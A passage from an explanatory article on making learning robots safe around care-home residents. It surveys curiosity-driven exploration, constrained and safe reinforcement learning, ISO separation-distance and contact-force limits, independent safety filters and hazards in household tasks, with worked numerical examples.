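Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 15 vague instructions for each of three tabletop tasks and compared the system's interpretation with a carefully written description, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The raw instructions scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Showing the system a picture of the intended result helped, but only dialogue with the user produced consistently high scores. The dialogue took an average of 3 rounds with a picture and 4.5 without, and sometimes as many as 11. Even after dialogue, the drives for the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, were invalid in 6 of 15 cases. The researchers trace most failures to ambiguity that remained after the dialogue. They also found that repeated runs gave essentially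 the same drives when a purpose was clear but often gave different ones when it was ambiguous, so disagreement between runs could prompt the robot to ask another question before it acts.

In a final test, in simulation and on a real robot, the system had to put a red cylinder in a box, or press a button if the cylinder was out of reach. It learned to finish in three or four steps. None of the purposes in these experiments concerned anyone's safety, and adding one would probably be awkward. In the apple formula, the drive depends only on where the apple ends up, so it falls to zero whether the arm carries the apple around a full cup or straight through it.

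### Curiosity about being gentle

An older experiment put the limit on the movement itself. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. They defined impact as the rise in force from one moment to the next,

m = max(0, f_after − f_before),

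and subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step:

penalty = (1 − a(m)) × m, where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2))).

The factor *a* expresses how acceptable an impact is. It is close to 1 for light touches and close to 0 for hard ones, so the penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton and about 3.9 for one of 4 newtons.

With the penalty alone, the hand learned to touch nothing, because it incurred the penalty long before it earned any reward for the task. With curiosity alone, it hit things too hard. In simulation, the hardest impact in a typical trial was between 5 and 15 newtons, and combining curiosity with the penalty reduced this to between 0 and 5 newtons. The best results came when the researchers made the hand curious about the penalty itself, by rewarding it for touches whose penalty it had predicted wrongly, with much less reward where the penalty was high. The hand then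 touched things often and lightly. In simulation, it also learned to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force without ever exceeding an impact of 3 newtons, the point at which the block "broke". The same approach worked best on a real hand pressing a foam block.

The result is neat, but the method would have several gaps in a care home. The formula penalizes sudden force, so a slow squeeze incurs almost no penalty. A jump from 0 to 20 newtons in one step incurs a penalty of about 20. If the hand, which receives 20 commands a second, spreads the same increase evenly over two seconds, the total penalty is less than 1. The slow push is better for a heavy box, as Huang and colleagues intended, but it could still hurt a resident whose fingers are between the gripper and a table. The hand also earns this kind of curiosity reward only by making contact, so, like the learning-progress robot,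 it would have a reason to keep touching a resident's sleeve.

A more general limitation is that Huang and colleagues add the penalty to the task reward, so a sufficiently important task justifies a harder impact. They treat this as a feature, and the trade-off is sensible for wear on a robot's tendons, but designers would usually want a limit that no reward can override to protect a person's hand.

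### Constraints on the skills a robot learns

Constrained skill discovery replaces the fixed penalty with a condition. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition), a method that lets a legged robot learn many ways of walking directly on hardware. URSA describes a skill by its average features. If the features record which feet are on the ground, the skill (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) is a gait that uses the left feet 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, perhaps a limp. In the main experiment, a neural network learned the features automatically by compressing the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers, and each skill *z* was a point in that two-dimensional space.

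For each skill, the robot solves this problem:

maximise V(s, z)

subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0.

V is the expected total reward from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. The reward is partly extrinsic here, since it favours walking forwards. ψ is the expected discounted total of the features, and multiplying it by (1 − γ) turns it into an average. The first condition therefore requires the robot's average behaviour to stay within a distance δ of the skill it has been asked to perform. C is the expected discounted total of a safety cost, which is zero or less only in states that the designers have declared safe. In words, the robot should walk forwards as well as it can in the requested style while keeping its expected safety cost at or below zero.

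The algorithm enforces the conditions with weights that it adjusts as it learns. When C rises above zero, the weight on safety keeps growing, and the reward and the requested style count for less and less, until the predicted cost comes down. This growing weight enforces safety more strongly than a fixed penalty would. But the algorithm responds to violations it has experienced or predicted, so the robot can still fall over while learning what makes it fall.

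The robot's cost at each moment is 0.7 minus its upright score, so standing very straight gives a negative cost, which can offset a positive one. Nine steps at a score of 0.9 contribute −1.8 and one step at a score of 0 contributes +0.7, so the total is −1.1 and the robot meets the condition, even though it was badly tilted for one step in ten. (This ignores discounting, which changes little over ten steps.) In a second experiment, Grillotti and colleagues used a cost that cannot go below zero, which prevents this offsetting. Anyone adapting the method to protect people should do the same, because safe behaviour at other times doesn't undo an injury.

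The hardware test used five hours of data from a Unitree A1, the same type of four-legged robot that Cui and colleagues used. The robot learned a world model from those data and did most of its practice inside it. The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot search its repertoire for a gait that still worked. URSA outperformed the methods it was compared with in 3 of 5 damage scenarios on the real robot and in 5 of 9 in simulation. The real-world figures come from only two runs, but they are decent evidence that a varied repertoire helps a damaged robot keep walking. The test also showed that a robot can learn on hardware for hours with a limit on its posture. That limit did not account for the surroundings, and a person had to put the robot back when it left its arena.

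In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen and colleagues avoid learning on the real machine altogether. They split the robot's state into parts, such as position and heading, and give each part its own intrinsic reward. They then add two sorts of safety term:

r = Σ λᵢ rᵢ + λ_style r_style + r_penalties.

The rᵢ are the intrinsic rewards and the λs are weights. The "style factor" rewards a neutral, stable behaviour, in this case standing still with a level body and only the feet in contact. Because the policy receives the weights as an input, an operator can increase the style factor's weight during use to bring the robot back towards that behaviour. The penalties always apply. They discourage high torques and movements beyond the joints' limits, and turning upside down incurs a penalty of 5,000.

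The researchers tested the style factor by training in simulation five times with it and five times without it. The style factor reduced forbidden thigh contacts from 4.04% of steps to 0.03%, and forbidden contacts of the main body from 0.46% to zero. It also made the robot's skills easier to tell apart, so in this case the safety improvement did not reduce variety. The skills that transferred to the real robot, an ANYmal-D, were learned with the style factor.

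The failures are more informative about how the robot might behave in a day room. When Cathomen and colleagues rewarded the simulated robot for moving a 10 kg box, it seldom learned to walk up to the box and push it in a controlled way, and many of the pushing skills it did learn relied on forceful collisions. With no task reward, it also failed to learn to avoid randomly placed obstacles. The style factor had taught the robot to look after its own posture and limbs, but not the things around it. The researchers acknowledge that the method lacks hard safety guarantees.

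A style factor for the care-home robot might reward holding the arm folded and the base still. This would be a good default in the middle of an empty floor, but a bad one when the robot is in the doorway to the toilet or holding a cup of hot tea over someone's lap.

Empowerment could supply a safety term that does refer to other people. In the earlier choice between the middle of the room (3 bits for the robot, 1 for a resident) and the alcove (2 bits each), designers could set a floor of 1.5 bits for the resident and subtract a penalty for any shortfall:

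r = E_robot − β × max(0, 1.5 − E_human).

The middle of the room then scores 3 − 0.5β and the alcove scores 2, so the robot chooses the alcove only if β is greater than 2. If the designers make the floor a constraint instead, the middle is ruled out whatever it offers the robot. A floor applied to each person separately also prevents one resident's many options from making up for another's lack of them. The floor is still subject to the problems of measuring empowerment, including the case of the resident whose 10 bits come from a lamp. This design is a sketch and would need testing.

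### Exploring only where a model predicts safety

The methods described so far make unsafe behaviour rarer as training goes on. Safe exploration is stricter, because the robot must meet its safety condition throughout training, including at the start, when it has the least data. It therefore has to predict the results of an action before trying it, using an imperfect model. The usual approach is pessimistic. The robot keeps a set of models that all fit its observations so far, and takes an action only if it is safe under every one of them.

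Suppose the care-home robot plans to push a footstool and let it slide. A resident's feet are 0.30 m beyond the stool. The distance a stool slides after release is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed at release, μ the coefficient of friction between stool and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The robot has no exact value for μ, but treats three values as plausible.

| Friction μ | Slide after release at 1.0 m/s | Slide after release at 0.5 m/s |
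|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| 0.3 | 0.17 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.1 | 0.51 m | 0.13 m |

At 1.0 m/s, the three predictions average 0.26 m, so a robot that used the average would push the stool. A pessimistic robot would not, because one plausible model predicts that the stool will hit the resident's feet. It can push at 0.5 m/s, which is safe in all three models. If the stool then slides 0.04 m, the robot can discard the lowest friction value, and the faster push becomes permissible. The robot thus uses data from permitted actions to expand what it may do.

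The example also shows how pessimism can fail. If someone has just mopped the floor and the true friction coefficient is 0.05, the stool slides about 1 m at the higher speed, which none of the three models predicted. All three models also describe only the floor, so they don't allow for the resident stretching out her legs.

Some such assumptions are unavoidable, because a robot that knows nothing about its surroundings can learn that an action is dangerous only by trying it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) defines a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely under every outcome its model allows. The paper proves that once the robot has found the largest zone its model permits, it can expand that zone only if data from inside also provide information about what lies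 outside. This requires some form of continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Exploring a larger zone then provides more data, which improve the model and allow a still larger zone, until neither can improve further. The paper's algorithm reached this point in classic control problems without violating any constraints.

A real robot cannot check every possible model, so Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number, M, at random. Before each episode, their algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward that satisfies

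J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_m.

J_c is the expected total safety cost over an episode, and d is the safety budget. The margin Δ allows for the slight difference between even the best sample and reality. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough for the robot to learn something. This makes curiosity a minimum requirement rather than a bonus. Once no safe policy meets that requirement, exploration ends and the robot uses the best safe policy it has found.

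The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the truth. If each sample has a 1% chance of that, the robot needs 299 samples to be 95% sure of having one. The chance shrinks quickly as more numbers are needed to describe the state. Under the paper's formula, if it is 1% for one number, it is one in a million for three, and the robot needs about 3 million samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer worked in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover a robot that uses fewer, so those experiments are the only evidence that it is safe.

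*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good at the task. The robot tries a more ambitious policy and tracks its total safety cost so far. Before each action, it adds that total to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, it switches immediately instead. For example, with a budget of 1.0 and a cost so far of 0.4, the robot may take an action with a forecast of 0.5, because the sum is 0.9. An action with a forecast of 0.7 would bring the sum to 1.1, so the robot switches to the cautious policy.

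The forecast includes a margin for uncertainty, which makes unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. But when the robot plans its next attempt inside the learned model, it also receives an intrinsic reward for that uncertainty, which encourages it to explore. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robot stays within its safety limit in every episode with high probability and its performance approaches the best that is safely possible.

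Both groups tested their algorithms on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Wendl and colleagues started with a cautious policy from a simulator and ran the experiment five times. The car stayed within its safety budget throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. Vignola and colleagues started with recorded data from the real car and ran their experiment three times. Their car also stayed within budget, while a version that used only the average prediction did worse on safety during training, as the footstool example would suggest. These results are good evidence that pessimism can work outside a simulator.

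The guarantees are narrower than "safe throughout learning" suggests, because both theorems limit only the expected cost of an episode. If an injury has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that injures someone in one episode out of a hundred is within the limit. If an episode is an afternoon in the day room, that could mean three or four injuries a year. Both groups name stricter limits on individual states as a problem for future work, along with learning that doesn't depend on resetting the robot after each episode. A robot in a day room would need the second as well, because the room can't be reset.

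The theorems also assume well-behaved random disturbances and a known bound on how complicated the true dynamics can be. They assume that the designers have, or know to exist, a policy that is safe in all the initial models. A simulator can help produce that policy, but the guarantee requires knowing how far the real room might differ from the simulated one, which a simulator alone cannot show. The sampling theorem applies to a statistical model called a Gaussian process, but the cars used groups of neural networks to estimate uncertainty. The car experiments therefore support the principle without strictly confirming the theorem.

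In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) come closer to household work, since their robot has to handle objects whose weight and stability it doesn't know. They limit the danger in each state rather than the average danger. Each state has an unknown danger score that must stay below a threshold, and the robot estimates this score from states it has already tried. Before entering a new state, the robot also checks that it can get there and back through safe states despite random variation in how things move. This check would stop the care-home robot from squeezing behind an armchair where it might get stuck. They tested the method in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm.

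In exchange, they assume that the robot starts in a safe area, observes its state fully, and knows the probabilities of each action's possible results. They also assume that danger changes gradually:

|q(x) − q(z)| ≤ L × distance(x, z).

Here q is the danger score and L is the fastest rate at which it can change. If the robot measures a score of 0.2, with a threshold of 1.0 and an L of 4 per metre, every state within 0.2 m of the measured one is safe. Assuming such a limit on the rate of change is reasonable for a bottle that leans a little more each time the arm pushes it. The assumption fails for hazards that depend on meaning, such as the two identical-looking cups of tea, because their danger differs even though the distance between them is zero, which no value of L allows.

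### Who writes the safe set, and whom it protects

Even a strong algorithm enforces a condition that somebody has written. Grillotti and colleagues list learning the safety boundary from data as future work, and Cathomen and colleagues name their hand-made safety terms as a limitation. So far, researchers have mostly written conditions about the robot and the objects around it.

| Work | What the safety condition or penalty covers | What the real machine worked with |
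|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Sudden force on the robot's own fingertips | A foam block |
| Grillotti and colleagues | The robot's posture | The floor of an arena |
| Cathomen and colleagues | The robot's posture, contacts and joint loads | The ground, under an operator's commands |
| Wendl and colleagues | Collisions with obstacles | Tyres |
| Vignola and colleagues | Energy lost in collisions | Tyres |
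| Shinde and colleagues | A danger score for each state | Objects with unknown properties |

The trials with the hand, the legged robots and the cars did not test how the robot behaves around a bystander within its reach, although people were near some of the machines. Someone had to return the Unitree A1 to its arena, and an operator was commanding the ANYmal-D. The methods do give bystanders some indirect protection, since a robot that stays upright won't fall on anyone and a hand that has learned to be gentle with foam may be gentle with fingers. That is a reason to use them, but it doesn't show that a resident would be safe.

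The obvious remedy is to include people in the definition of the safe set, but a simple rule is not enough. A rule that no person may be within half a metre of the arm would prevent the robot from handing anyone a cup. It would also depend on the robot recognising a person who is mostly under a blanket, and it would not stop the robot from moving a walking frame out of someone's reach.

In a feasible zone, the robot must be able to stay safe under every outcome its model allows, and any realistic model allows for a resident walking up to it. Unless the robot can always back away, the resident can break the half-metre rule on her own, so no action is safe in the required sense and the feasible zone is empty. An algorithm that enforced the rule under such a model could not start. It could start if the model left out the resident's freedom to move, but its safety guarantee would then be meaningless.

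A more workable condition restricts what the robot does when someone is close, for example by requiring the arm to be still whenever a person is within half a metre. The robot can keep this rule by itself, as long as it brakes in time. The arm needs 0.4 s to stop, and a resident walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time, so it has to start braking while she is still at least 0.9 m away.

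A rule this simple can be enforced outside the learner, where the learner's errors need not affect it. In URSA, the robot predicts its rewards and safety costs with the same world model. If that model fails to register a resident's hand, the robot will misjudge both what the movement achieves and whether it is safe. A separate safety filter with its own sensors could still detect the hand.

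## Adding an independent safety filter and physical limits

The main reason to keep a safety filter separate from the policy it checks is that a continuing learner's policy may change every day, while the filter can stay exactly as engineers tested it. The filter is also easier to test because it has a much smaller job. It needs only the distance between the arm and a resident, the arm's speed and the time the arm takes to stop, not the reason the arm is moving towards her.

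A safety filter works only if it can override the robot's controller. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) describes a small robot that simulated each of its possible next moves and gave the dangerous ones a very low score. The scores then went to the robot's controller, which could in principle still pick a dangerous move. That may be tolerable with a fixed controller, but one that learns might come to ignore the scores. The simulations also ran only about twice a second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 0.8 m between runs.

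The filter should also share as little as possible with the system it supervises. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a safety system around a humanoid robot and added an obstacle stop that ran on the robot's own computer. They left that stop out of their safety argument because they had not established how reliable or independent it was. For the care-home robot, independence means separate sensors, a separate computer, and settings that the learning process cannot change.

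### How much distance the robot needs

The oldest kind of filter keeps people and moving machinery apart. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough that it is still before anyone can reach it. ISO, the international standards organisation, calls the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part the protective separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists its parts:

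S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s the time it takes to stop once braking begins, and S_s the distance it travels while braking. C allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, that gets closer before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. For the care-home robot, with 0.20 m for these three margins together, the sum is:

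| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| The arm's travel before braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The arm's travel while braking | 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Margins | | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | | **1.09 m** |

More than half the distance comes from the person's movement. The total is longer than the 0.9 m in the half-metre rule described earlier, mainly because that rule assumed a resident walking at 1 m/s, whereas a visitor may walk at 1.6 m/s.

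A slower arm needs less room, so the filter can also work backwards from the measured distance *d* to the highest speed it may allow. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual rule, which amounts to

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h,

where *a* is the robot's braking deceleration and C now stands for all the margins together. The care-home arm brakes at about 3.3 m/s². It may therefore move at 1.0 m/s when the nearest person is 1.09 m away and at 0.5 m/s when she is 0.69 m away, and it must be still at 0.36 m.

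Many industrial systems use a simpler method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with two zones. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. In between, its speed falls linearly as the person gets closer. If the care-home robot's zones end at 0.36 m and 1.09 m, its speed at 0.69 m is 0.45 m/s, slightly below the 0.5 m/s that the formula allows. The linear rule stays below the formula's limit at every distance between the two zone boundaries.

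### Why an unknown next motion costs so much room

An engineer who programs a pallet-stacking arm knows its path, and can use smaller separation distances where the arm moves slowly, carries nothing or swings away from the walkway. An exploring robot's path isn't known in advance, so a fixed separation distance has to be large enough for the worst case, in which the arm moves at top speed straight towards the nearest person, with the heaviest permitted load, in the posture from which it is slowest to stop.

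Suppose the base is parked and the arm can reach 0.7 m to any side. A rule that measures distance from the base has to treat everything within that reach as already occupied. The required distance is then 0.70 m for the arm, 0.64 m for the person and 0.20 m for margins, or 1.54 m in all. People would have to stay outside a circle of about 7.5 m² whenever the arm moved, so in a day room full of armchairs the arm could hardly ever move.

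The worst-case values also have to hold when the robot's performance degrades. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs about 1.9 m of separation when everything is working properly. With 60 ms more reaction time, weaker brakes and 0.10 m more uncertainty in the sensing, it needs about 2.86 m, and 0.70 m of the increase comes from the brakes. If wear doubled the care-home arm's braking time to 0.6 s, its distance would grow from 1.09 m to 1.72 m. Only 0.15 m of that increase is extra travel by the arm, and the other 0.48 m is how far the person walks during the extra braking time.

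*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes that a person will approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, because its workspace is small. This lenient assumption may be fair for someone standing at a bench, but people can come through the door of a day room faster than that.

### How hard the robot may touch someone

Keeping everyone at a distance would prevent the robot from handing over a cup. Power and force limiting instead allows contact but limits how hard it can be. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can trap part of the body against something.

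For a transient contact, the calculation treats the body as a spring. The collision turns the energy of motion into compression, so ½μv² = ½F²/k, and the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(kμ), with μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h).

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For the chest, ISO's technical specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), gives F = 280 N, k = 25 N/mm and m_h = 40 kg. The arm's effective mass is 10 kg, so μ is 8 kg and the permitted speed is about 0.63 m/s. At its full speed of 1.0 m/s, the arm would hit the chest with a force of about 447 N.

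The specification warned that its force values would change. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218-2, now includes part of the specification's content. The standard seems to have kept the chest figure. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, take an energy limit of 1.6 J for the chest from the standard's final draft, and 280 N at 25 N/mm works out at 1.57 J.

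Thumm and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts all of the robot's energy at the point of contact and makes no allowance for the person's ability to recoil. The speeds below come from applying their limits to the care-home arm.

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed for a 10 kg arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt | 1.6 J | 0.57 m/s |
| Lower arm, blunt | 1.3 J | 0.51 m/s |
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 J | 0.31 m/s |
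| Face, blunt | 0.11 J | 0.15 m/s |
| Any of these, trapped by an edge | 0.02 J | 0.06 m/s |

The chest is therefore a poor basis for the robot's general speed limit, because the face of someone sitting in an armchair is at about the height where a robot handles cups. The final draft also allowed a general reduced speed of 0.25 m/s, but Thumm and colleagues point out that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed. The care-home arm moving at 0.25 m/s has 0.31 J of kinetic energy, nearly three times the limit for the face.

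The limits may be too high for residents. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, traces them to a project on workplaces with collaborative robots, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare from its scope. A force that a factory worker finds unpleasant may tear the skin of someone aged 90. Care homes would do better to treat these limits as upper bounds than as targets.

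### Limits built into the hardware

A filter can fail, so it helps if the robot is physically unable to do much damage. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes Class I, a category of robot introduced by the 2025 standard. A Class I robot's moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, its tool moves no faster than 0.25 m/s, and it pushes with no more than 50 N. The machine itself must be incapable of exceeding these limits, so a software limit doesn't count. According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 N is below the pain threshold of every body part tested in the underlying study.

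The care-home robot would not qualify, since its arm is too fast and the rule counts the weight of a moving base, but its designers can still apply the same idea. Gearing the motors so that the arm cannot exceed 0.5 m/s reduces the energy of a blow from 5 J to 1.25 J and the separation distance from 1.09 m to 0.69 m, whatever the policy or the filter does. The designers can also round and pad the gripper, and fit mechanical stops that keep the arm below the face of a seated resident, though it could then no longer reach a high shelf. Each measure removes some useful skills along with the dangerous ones, but none depends on recognising a person.

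### Reachability: checking everywhere the person could be

Thumm and colleagues' filter, SARA shield, gives back much of the room that fixed zones waste. It doesn't need to know what the robot will do in the next minute, only in the next few milliseconds. In each control cycle it works like this:

1. The filter takes the next short stretch of the motion the policy wants and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, ending in a full stop.
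2. It calculates all the space each part of the robot could occupy during that combined motion. It does the same for each part of the person's body, assuming that it can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s and allowing for sensor error and delay.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, contact is impossible and the motion is safe.
4. If they do overlap, the filter checks whether the robot could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of itself. This is impossible if, for instance, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface.
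5. It compares the robot's energy with the limit for that body part, that kind of contact and the shape of the robot at that point.

If the motion passes, the robot carries out the short stretch and the cycle repeats. If it fails, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that the filter approved in the previous cycle. Because the robot starts at rest and never takes a step without an approved way to stop, by induction it always has one. This holds whether the command came from a sensible policy or a badly damaged one.

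Thumm and colleagues first measured how much work a robot could still do under different filters. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated the robot's response to the recordings.

| Filter | Share of the unfiltered robot's motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
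| Reachability, no contact allowed | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, every contact treated as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The first row shows how much a fixed worst-case zone restricts the robot, and the third row shows how much of that restriction a filter removes by checking only the next moment. In a test with a person working beside a real robot arm, the arm completed 93.7% of its motion with SARA shield and 55.9% with the version that allowed no contact.

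They then tested trapping contacts by having the arm strike a certified force-measuring device five times for each combination of five body parts and four shapes, from blunt to sharp-edged. No measured force exceeded its limit. For free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum at five energy settings and six pendulum masses, and the pendulum never swung away with more energy than the setting allowed.

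This is strong evidence that the filter controls the energy of a collision when it knows where the person is. In the trapping tests, however, the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the sensing was not tested. The arm also had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the point of contact with the pendulum, less than half that of the care-home arm. And the method assumes that people don't move into a painful contact themselves, but a resident who loses her balance could fall onto the arm, quite possibly faster than 1.6 m/s.

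### Barrier functions: slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function is a number that engineers calculate from the current situation. It is positive in the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Parma and colleagues built one from the separation rule:

h = d_min − C.

Here d_min is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now, and C is the least distance they accept, 0.25 m. To predict d_min, the filter uses the person's current speed and acceleration. It then allows only commands that satisfy

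dh/dt + γh ≥ 0.

The robot may use up its safety margin, but only more slowly as the margin shrinks. With γ at about 9.7 per second, one of the values they used, a margin of 0.10 m can shrink at up to 0.97 m/s, a margin of 0.01 m at up to 0.10 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. Among the commands that pass, the filter picks the one closest to the robot's original command.

Parma and colleagues compared an ordinary speed-and-separation filter with two versions of a barrier filter in a simulation of 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work. The ordinary filter kept the arm exactly on its path but stopped it so often that it finished only 41 laps. With a barrier filter that let it swerve freely, the arm finished 994 laps but reached just 63% of the points on the route and swerved into the operator's workspace. With the second version, which kept the arm close to the path and could slow it down,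 the arm finished 789 laps and reached 93% of the points. The second version is the better choice for the day room, since an arm that swerves away from one resident may swerve into another.

In tests on a real arm, the barrier value sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. The filter did brake, and Parma and colleagues suggest a larger C, but the episodes show that their mathematical guarantee depends on a good enough forecast of the person's movement. The software also failed to find a command within its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, which at 500 cycles a second is about seven times an hour. Each time, the robot repeated its previous command, which is probably harmless for 2 ms.

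Both kinds of filter can supervise a learner. In a care home, the case for reachability is stronger because it covers every movement a resident could make up to a stated speed, without requiring a prediction of which one they will make.

### People the sensors miss

All these calculations start from a measured distance, which for a laser scanner mounted low on the robot is the distance to a resident's shins. If her shins are 1.09 m away, the filter allows full speed. But if she is leaning forward with a hand stretched out 0.6 m in front of her shins, the hand is only 0.49 m away, and the arm should be moving at about 0.2 m/s. Designers can increase C to allow for the lean, which also enlarges the zone, or add sensors that detect the whole body. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the body with a camera and used a radar-camera sensor as a second check on the person's position.

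A blanket, a high-backed chair or another resident can still hide someone, so the filter should treat any space hidden from the sensors as possibly occupied. This matters more for an exploring robot, because a novelty reward draws it towards the places its sensors have observed least. Trials on the real robot need to establish how often the filter may miss someone and how to test that.

### Robots that cannot simply stop

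Cutting the power is a safe response for the care-home robot if its brakes engage without electricity, but a walking robot falls over when it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because safety engineers assume that ordinary machines are harmless without power.

They examined the gap with a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. When someone crossed a light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller commanded the robot to stop and remain standing. Established methods could account for everything until the controller sent that command. After that, safety depended on the robot's own balancing software, whose failure rate no one could calculate.

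Because the filter needs the robot's motor skills to carry out a stop, it loses much of its independence in a learning robot. A humanoid in a day room should at least have a frozen balancing policy that the exploring policy cannot alter. It could also stay low. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 avoids people, stops, or lowers itself to a seated position when they come near. A seated robot has less far to fall, but sitting down takes time. If it takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m, and the distance rule has to include that.

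### What the robot is holding

A safety filter may account for the shape of the gripper but not for an object it is holding, such as a fork. In the contact table above, an edge lowers the energy limit for a trapped hand from 0.49 J to 0.02 J, and the permitted speed from 0.31 m/s to 0.06 m/s. Even these lower limits may be too high, because Thumm and colleagues' limits for sharp shapes treat human skin as similar to an animal's dew claws. Since an exploring robot chooses which objects to pick up, the filter should treat any unidentified object in the gripper as sharp.

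Hot drinks are a different problem because they can scald someone without any speed or force. They also make it harder to stop safely. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. A walking person covers about 0.22 m in the extra 0.14 s, so a robot has to start braking earlier when its cup is full than when it is empty. If someone steps out too late for the gentle stop, the robot has no good option. The simplest solution for the care-home robot is to put lids on the cups.

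### Harms that no distance rule captures

A robot can cause harm without breaking any limit on distance, speed or force, for example by moving a resident's walking frame or swapping two cups of tea. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord is looped round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm pulls the pitcher off the table without ever coming near it. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint, stops partway through rinsing the cloth, and later uses the cloth, which looks clean when folded, to wipe a pale chair.

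They describe two things a protection needs to keep working in an ordinary home. The first, protection validity, means that the rule the robot is enforcing still matches what people want protected, given the current scene and what happened earlier. Validity is lost if, for example, the robot has lost track of the dirty cloth. The second, protection viability, means that the robot still has a way to obey the rule, which it no longer does if it has left itself no time to stop without spilling.

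To keep rules valid, Tsai and colleagues propose giving the robot its safety requirements separately from its tasks, with a record of who set each requirement and who may change it. A visitor could then ask for a biscuit but could not cancel the rule against feeding residents. When safety depends on a fact the robot cannot see, such as where the cord runs, it should look from another angle, ask, or leave the lamp alone. It should also keep each obligation in memory until it has physical evidence of having met it. If the care-home robot has moved a walking frame, it would keep the obligation open until it confirms with its camera that the frame is back beside its owner, even if other tasks come up first.

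One proposal for keeping rules viable is to add a fast safety layer that can act before slower reasoning finishes, and to predict danger while the robot still has a safe way out. If the robot abandons a task safely, for example by setting a hot drink down out of reach, that should count as a success for safety.

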